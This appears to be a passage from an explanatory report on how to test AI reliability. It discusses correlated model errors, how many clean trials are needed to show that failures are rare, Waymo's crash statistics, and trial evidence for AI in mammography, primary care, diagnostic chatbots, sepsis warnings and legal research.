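Other tests support the objection. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of requests to other software, the leading models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when all five attempts had to succeed, while the small model GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 26.3. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming in a game engine, found that ranking models by single attempts or by success in all five gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90). These results seem to contradict the Princeton finding about small models, but much of the difference probably comes from the measures.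 The Princeton score also rewards an agent for failing every time, whereas the newer tests count only repeated success.

Greater capability clearly improves consistency, but by how much varies a lot from one kind of work to another. Rabanser and colleagues add that autonomous use requires more reliability than supervised use.

### One model, many deployers

Consistency has a drawback when thousands of organisations use the same model. If they all use Agent A, it fails on the same two tasks for every one of them. This is correlated error, the tendency of mistakes to fall on the same cases.

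If 1,000 clinics each see a patient with the same rare disease, and each doctor independently has a 5% chance of missing it, about 50 patients get the wrong diagnosis. If every clinic instead relies on one perfectly consistent model that misses 5% of rare diseases, all 1,000 patients get the right diagnosis unless this disease is one the model misses, in which case all 1,000 get the wrong one. The average over many diseases is still 50, but the wrong diagnoses come in clusters of 1,000. The developer can correct the mistake everywhere with one update, which nobody could do with 1,000 doctors, but a bad update can spread a new mistake just as fast.

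The value of a second opinion depends on the correlation between errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. If two advisers have the same error rate e and their errors have a correlation of ρ,

chance that both are wrong = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

Two advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong 1% of the time if their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.2 between their errors raises this to 2.8%, and a correlation of 0.8 raises it to 8.2%, so the second adviser then adds very little.

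People's errors are correlated too, but apparently less than models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research on other questions. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks may share more errors than forecasters do.

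### Do different models make different mistakes?

Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for a second opinion. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and the errors in two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.91. The number of independent estimates that n correlated ones are worth is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

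so 30 runs of one model are worth about 1.1. Using two different models lowered the correlation to 0.59, which is better but still far from independent.

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that shared errors may become more common as models improve.

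Later evidence on leading models is mostly consistent with this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42. The correlation among Google's Gemini models was 0.40, so using models from different companies did not lower it. Pairing a leading model with one whose weights anyone can download lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the downloadable models were less accurate.

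Figures for pairs of models can also make a large group look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on the same 3.3% of questions. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.1%. Adding a sixteenth model is unlikely to help with the questions that all 15 got wrong.

At least one pair of models is an exception. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared patterns of error on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while most of the other models averaged 0.90 with one another. But in the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. The two studies used different model versions and different tasks, so a hospital that wants to use one model to check another would have to measure their shared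 errors on its own cases.

Shared errors can also affect people who never chose to use a model. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75^20) if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% were presumably weak candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected, so the simulation does not show how many people missed out on interviews because of the models' mistakes.

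## How much testing shows that serious errors are rare

In the Princeton experiment, each agent made 130 attempts at the airline tasks under normal conditions. An agent that wiped a customer's records on average once in every 1,000 attempts would have had an 88% chance (0.999^130) of completing all 130 without doing so. Its deployer would probably have learned almost nothing about its most damaging fault.

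### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed n tasks without a serious failure, and let p be its true chance of failing on each one. If the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely the run becomes. The usual practice is to find the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

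p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n tasks can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Even with no failures, the 130 airline attempts could rule out only rates above 2.3%. A test of 250 cases without a failure rules out rates above 1.2%. This limit matters for schemes such as Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, which relaxes doctors' checks after a set number of cases.

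If the tester sees k failures, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. Writing m for n × p, a good approximation for rare failures is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05

With k = 0 this gives m = 3 again. Each failure raises the bound, and with it the amount of testing needed.

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the failure rate | Tasks needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
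|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ n | 170,000 |

### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the equivalent requirement for driving without an injury is 3.9 million miles.

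Showing that the cars are better than people takes far longer. Suppose their true death rate is 20% lower. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths and the cars 2.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over 5 billion miles, the expected numbers are 54 and 43. That gap is larger than the six or seven deaths by which a count of around 43 typically varies, but a study of that size would still have only a 50% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

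*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This makes little difference at 43 deaths but matters for a system much safer than people. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, then with the exact method they would have a better than 80% chance of proving within about 580 million miles that their death rate is lower.

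The death rate for human drivers fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. A developer who spends decades collecting test miles may therefore end up comparing its system with an outdated rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. That still looks right, since the best evidence now available was collected from cars that were already carrying passengers.

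### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. Its published percentages imply the following numbers of crashes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
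| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals here allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human rates as exact. They also assume that crashes happen independently. In Pan and colleagues' analysis of 479 occasions when four companies' test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode, Waymo's monthly numbers varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Similar clustering among injury crashes would widen the first interval only slightly, to 78–86%.

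The human figures depend on more choices. Waymo takes its own crashes from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. It counts any crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters.

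The fair human comparison for a driverless fleet's crash rate is crashed vehicles per mile, because a company records only its own cars' crashes and miles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Using crashes per mile for human drivers therefore makes the driverless fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

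### Deaths

At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of what Kalra and Paddock required. The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, since it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison and does not report deaths separately.

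So few deaths are expected that a single ambiguous case can change the result. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's rules for counting injuries include any case involving contact with its vehicle, regardless of fault. Counting one death instead of none would raise the upper bound on the death rate by more than half.

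Injuries are common enough to measure, but they can be used to infer the death rate only if the proportion of crashes that are severe stays the same. Waymo's data suggest that it doesn't. About 6% of the human injury crashes in the comparison involved a serious injury or death, against fewer than 2% of Waymo's. This difference favours Waymo, though the figures for serious crashes lack the correction for unreported ones. Another system could have fewer crashes overall but a higher proportion of severe ones.

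### Criticisms of the comparison

The most obvious complaint is that Waymo is assessing itself, although its crash reports are public and it publishes its mileage and calculations for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own study in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) treats Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

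Other kinds of data avoid some of these problems. Insurance claims come from people who were injured or whose cars were damaged. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the analysis with Waymo, so it is only partly independent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage figures because it compares the mix of crash types. It cannot show how often driverless cars crash, but its results are consistent with Waymo's finding that crashes at intersections fell the most.

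A second criticism concerns where and when the cars drive. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its five areas get hardly any snow. The company compares its cars with human drivers in the same districts but not at the same times of day, because it lacks data on when people drive. Crash rates are higher late at night. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and whether beating that average is good enough is a separate question. Waymo argues convincingly that trips without passengers don't account for the drop in injuries. Airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off fell by just as much as injuries did. None of these objections seems large enough to explain an 82% reduction on city streets, but the record offers little evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a snowstorm.

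Crash statistics are least useful for failures that rarely end in a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. It said that new software had fixed the fault in every vehicle by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to investigate in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the recorded incidents came after it. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). But a citation is issued only if someone records the violation, so this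 is weaker evidence than a count of the buses its cars passed correctly. Without that count, and the same one for human drivers, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are worse around school buses.

Yarin and Anand (2026) draw on their safety work at the taxi company Lyft in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*. They argue that crash rates leave out rides that go badly wrong for a passenger without the car hitting anything.

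### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators require more reliability than testing could ever show. In the United States and Europe, the maker of an airliner must show that any system failure likely to destroy the aircraft will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this limit on accident records. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such system-caused accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different ways to fail catastrophically, and divided that limit equally among them.

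By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure to show that the target of 1 in a billion per hour is met. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Engineers instead test the parts and calculate how their failures combine. If each of two independent units has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the target. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both units, such as a fire, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times too high. The rules therefore also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic.

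The result is only as good as the engineers' assumptions, including those about people, as the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The method also suits pumps and valves better than software, which does not wear out at a measurable rate. Regulators of aircraft software rely on strict procedures for writing it and checking it against detailed requirements. A model trained on millions of examples has no such requirements behind each of its decisions. Two copies of the model cannot serve as independent units either, because they share nearly all their errors.

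### Safety cases

A developer that cannot prove safety by testing alone can set out all its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo says it uses its safety case to explain the system, the methods for checking it and the results, to support the claim that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company lists possible hazards, sets criteria for each, and decides whether the evidence meets them before it releases a version. It treats the crash record as a later check on this process and says the record alone does not show that the cars are safe enough.

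A safety case for a program that renews prescriptions might begin with the claim that the program will seriously harm fewer than one patient in 100,000. Narrower claims would support this one, for example that the program always refuses to renew certain drugs and that it recognises dangerous combinations. Each would need its own evidence. A reviewer could then challenge a particular step in the argument instead of debating whether the program is safe in general.

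A developer usually writes its own safety case and can leave out a hazard that nobody thought of. An outside reviewer may spot the gap, or reports from real use may expose it. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why a safety case needs both outside review and reports from real use, and why the developer has to revise it when new evidence comes in.

### Updates and new places

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same throughout the n tasks. Updating the model, or using it for a different kind of patient or road, can alter p, so Pan and colleagues recommend recording every such change and retesting whatever it could affect.

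On a strict reading, each update would invalidate all earlier evidence, leaving very little. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, arguing that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting it by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. This is reasonable for judging the service's overall effect, but the pooled figure could hide a bad update for some time. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one before its own record showed that it was better. That might take only a few weeks, because Waymo's cars now cover millions of miles a week. But a hospital that sees ten patients a week with a given disease would wait almost six years for 3,000 cases.

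The same arithmetic applies to new places. Waymo had no serious crashes in three of its areas.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong enough to support a conclusion without data from other cities, and the Austin record is barely strong enough. In Atlanta, even a record with no serious crashes is compatible with a serious-crash rate higher than that of human drivers. Confidence about serious crashes there therefore depends on results from other cities and on the assumption that Atlanta's roads are similar.

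### Ways to need less testing

Stress tests concentrate on the situations in which a system is most likely to fail. Suppose a self-driving car meets a certain dangerous situation on one trip in 1,000. If testers stage that situation 3,000 times without a failure, they have shown that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such situations, which means the situation causes a failure on fewer than one trip in a million. The car would have to make 3 million ordinary trips to meet the situation as many times. The estimate holds only if the staged situations are as hard as the real ones and the testers know how often the real ones occur. It also leaves out failures in situations the testers did not think to stage.

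Simulation can supply even more examples, provided that the simulated world behaves like the real one. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are evidence that Waymo's cars will cause fewer deaths than human drivers. But human crashes include only mistakes that people make, so simulating them cannot reveal a crash that only a computer would cause.

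Developers can also release a system in stages, as Kalra and Paddock recommended when they called for pilot studies and for rules that change as evidence comes in. This limits how many people an unknown fault can hurt, but each expansion is still risky. After a first stage of 3,000 patients without a serious error, the true rate could still be almost one in 1,000, which would mean about 30 serious errors among the next 30,000 patients. The method assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones, although developers have good reason to start with the easiest cases. It also assumes that errors come to light before the next expansion, as car crashes usually do, but a missed cancer may take years to appear.

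## How AI systems perform in real use in medicine and law

By late 2026, AI had matched specialists in large trials of one medical task, reading mammograms to screen for breast cancer. The evidence for most other tasks in medicine and law is thinner or less favourable. AI systems mostly work under supervision, except in driverless taxis and a few schemes such as Utah's prescription renewals, so most trials measure what a professional achieves with AI's help, and few show how the AI would perform alone.

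### Mammograms that a radiologist still reads

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this double reading with a method in which AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms, about 90% of the total, and two read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI was used under supervision.

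The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. This reference standard does not depend on the readers' opinions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

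| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, which is a ratio of 1.2 between the two interval cancer rates. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result was narrowly within the margin. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The efficiency gains are clearer. According to Lund, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers.

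The benefit to patients of finding those extra cancers is less certain. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), but interval cancers fell by only about 11 (from 93 to 82). Most of the extra tumours would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Some of these women benefited from an earlier diagnosis, but others may have had tumours that grew too slowly to ever need treatment. If most of the extra tumours were cancers that would otherwise have been found later, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening.

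Radiologists have also found more cancers with AI in routine breast screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, describes a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those not using it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. In a Danish study, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and the false positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study randomised women, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

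A programme that buys a different AI system cannot assume it will do as well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2015 to 2025, found that AI systems working alone gave a random image with cancer a higher score than a random healthy image 89% of the time on average. In a new programme, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. The analysis concludes that AI works well as a second reader but that nobody has produced the evidence needed to let it replace radiologists.

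### Mammograms that only the AI reads

The closest thing to that evidence comes from a trial in Córdoba, Spain, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026). In the method tested, AI scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal without human review, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. All 31,301 women also had ordinary double reading, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same images and no patient depended on the AI alone.

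| | AI method | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women whose images a radiologist read | 11,384 | 31,301 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The AI method found more cancers with 63.6% less reading, but it failed the test for recalls, which rose by 14.8% when the limit was a relative increase of 5%. This meant about 220 more women called back and 30 more cancers found. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either method, so a programme with enough staff for the follow-up tests might well accept the increase.

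The AI method found 54 cancers that the double readers missed, and the double readers found 24 that the AI method missed. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI had cleared 11 of those 24 as low risk. The other 13 had gone to the radiologists working with AI, who missed them.

The AI missed 11 cancers among the 19,917 women it cleared, or about one in 1,800. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,100. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a newer kind of mammogram that builds a three-dimensional picture. The AI missed about one cancer per 1,000 women it cleared with tomosynthesis, compared with one per 5,000 with ordinary mammograms. Both rates are low, but a clinic that uses tomosynthesis should not rely on the overall average. The count also leaves out any cancers that both methods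 missed, because the trial did not measure interval cancers.

In Britain, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from the National Health Service (NHS). Working alone, the system detected 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). Both detection rates look low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough for new cancers to appear. They then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the score at which the system flags a case, so a hospital that had switched the system on without this step would have had the wrong setting.

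England began a much larger trial, called EDITH, in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, the trial's registry entry, it will compare two human readers with two alternatives, one in which AI replaces the second reader and one in which AI sorts the mammograms first. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) already describes the AI as being as accurate as a human expert at finding cancer. EDITH should show whether this is also true in ordinary clinics.

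Another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI for a job that radiologists do not routinely do, which was to pick out women who had a high risk of cancer despite a clear mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the December 2026 results, in which "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI scan. This is good evidence for combining AI with MRI, but the trial did not compare the AI with a radiologist.

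### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Screening involves one type of image and one disease, whereas primary care covers almost any condition. In Kenya, many patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics, gave its officers a tool called AI Consult. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, checks the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. The officer decides what to do about each warning.

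An early study of about 40,000 patient visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), found that clinical officers with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and says she would have sent the child home without the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

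Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of a nearly identical tool in 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

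In the same trial, expert reviewers judged that officers with AI were more likely to have written down an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Several things could explain why patients did no better. Many illnesses in primary care clear up regardless of treatment, and the failure rate was only 2%, which left little room for improvement. Penda already audits its officers' work, so the tool might help more in a worse clinic. The AI may also have improved the notes more than the care, since officers prescribed antibiotics for fever about as often with it as without it.

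The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's decision unjustified in 72% of cases.

The tool cost about four cents per patient and saved 15 cents on antibiotics. No serious harm was traceable to it, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also had no group of doctors for comparison, so it cannot show whether the AI performs at expert level.

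### Diagnostic chatbots with real patients

Google's chatbot AMIE interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. Most studies of it have used actors playing patients. Google reports that AMIE matched 21 primary care doctors at managing disease over time. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes expert-level performance in a study with 300 video consultations. But actors describe their symptoms from a script, and real patients may forget or hide things.

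Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it, and the patient's own doctor received the transcript. The Lancet has published the study, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

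No physician had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but by the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. Brodeur and colleagues describe three cases in which physicians stepped in without stopping the chat, including one in which AMIE had placed a patient's past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

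Of the 100 patients, 98 kept their appointments, and researchers checked their medical records eight weeks later. The correct diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and among its first seven in 90%. Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

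These results are weaker evidence than they seem that AMIE and the doctors performed equally well. The doctors could examine their patients, and most had also read AMIE's transcript, so they were not an independent baseline. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which was often just the opinion of a doctor who had seen AMIE's list. This may have made AMIE look more accurate than it was.

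The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems. Two such patients passed the screening anyway because the reason they gave for the appointment was not what they wanted to discuss. An autonomous chatbot would have to recognise such patients by itself. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger, randomised trial with the American healthcare company Included Health.

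### When the public asks a chatbot

Unlike AMIE's patients, most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no doctor watching and no appointment within days. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford studied this situation with 1,298 British adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read a description of an illness and had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

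The models did very well at naming a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly, but people who used the same models did much worse.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during a chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
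| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

The first drop in the table happened largely because people left things out. In 16 of 30 chats that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never supplied the rest. A doctor would have asked for the missing details. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

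The second drop happened after the model had mentioned the right condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per chat on average, and about a third were correct. Participants had to choose among them without medical knowledge, and their final lists were barely more accurate than the models' suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also tried to predict these failures without human participants. A model's scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it. Simulated participants, played by another model, got better results than real people and did not reproduce the variation among them.

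The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or take more care over the answer. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. AMIE's results suggest that better questioning can help, since AMIE leads the interview and confirms the details with the patient before suggesting anything. The second drop may be harder to fix. Even with the full description, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so people could follow the advice exactly and still make the wrong choice.

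### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, offered hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted it before anyone independent had tested it, and hundreds came to use it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

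Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alarms for 18% of all stays, but only about one alarm in eight was correct. It scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without sepsis 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not already given them timely antibiotics. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it.

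In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model with a different definition of when sepsis starts, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the original version did no better than chance on predictions made before doctors began to suspect sepsis. Much of its apparent skill had come from signs in the record that a doctor was already worried, such as an order for a blood test. A test of any warning system therefore has to check whether the warnings come early enough to give staff new information.

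### Legal research

Lawyers can often check an AI system's answer more easily than doctors can, because they can look up the cases it cites. Legal research tools try to prevent invented cases by first searching a database of real ones, then having a model write an answer from the results. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested leading tools on about 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

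Most of these errors would be harder to catch than an invented case. A tool might cite a real decision but misstate what the court decided, or rely on one that a higher court has since overruled. A lawyer who only checks that the case exists would miss both.

The Stanford and Yale study did not compare AI tools with lawyers. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI did, giving about 200 research questions to three legal AI tools, ChatGPT and lawyers working without AI. The AI systems scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. The results cannot be used to measure how much the tools had improved since 2024, because the largest legal publishers did not take part and the two studies scored answers differently. But they suggest that AI can match lawyers on a self-contained research question. The test did not cover working out which question to ask, which a lawyer with a real client also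 has to do. Both studies predate the current models, which may make fewer errors.

### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It passed 500 cases in November 2025, when it was growing by several a day. Many of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but lawyers at large firms have made the same mistake. In October 2025 two American federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft court orders that contained serious errors.

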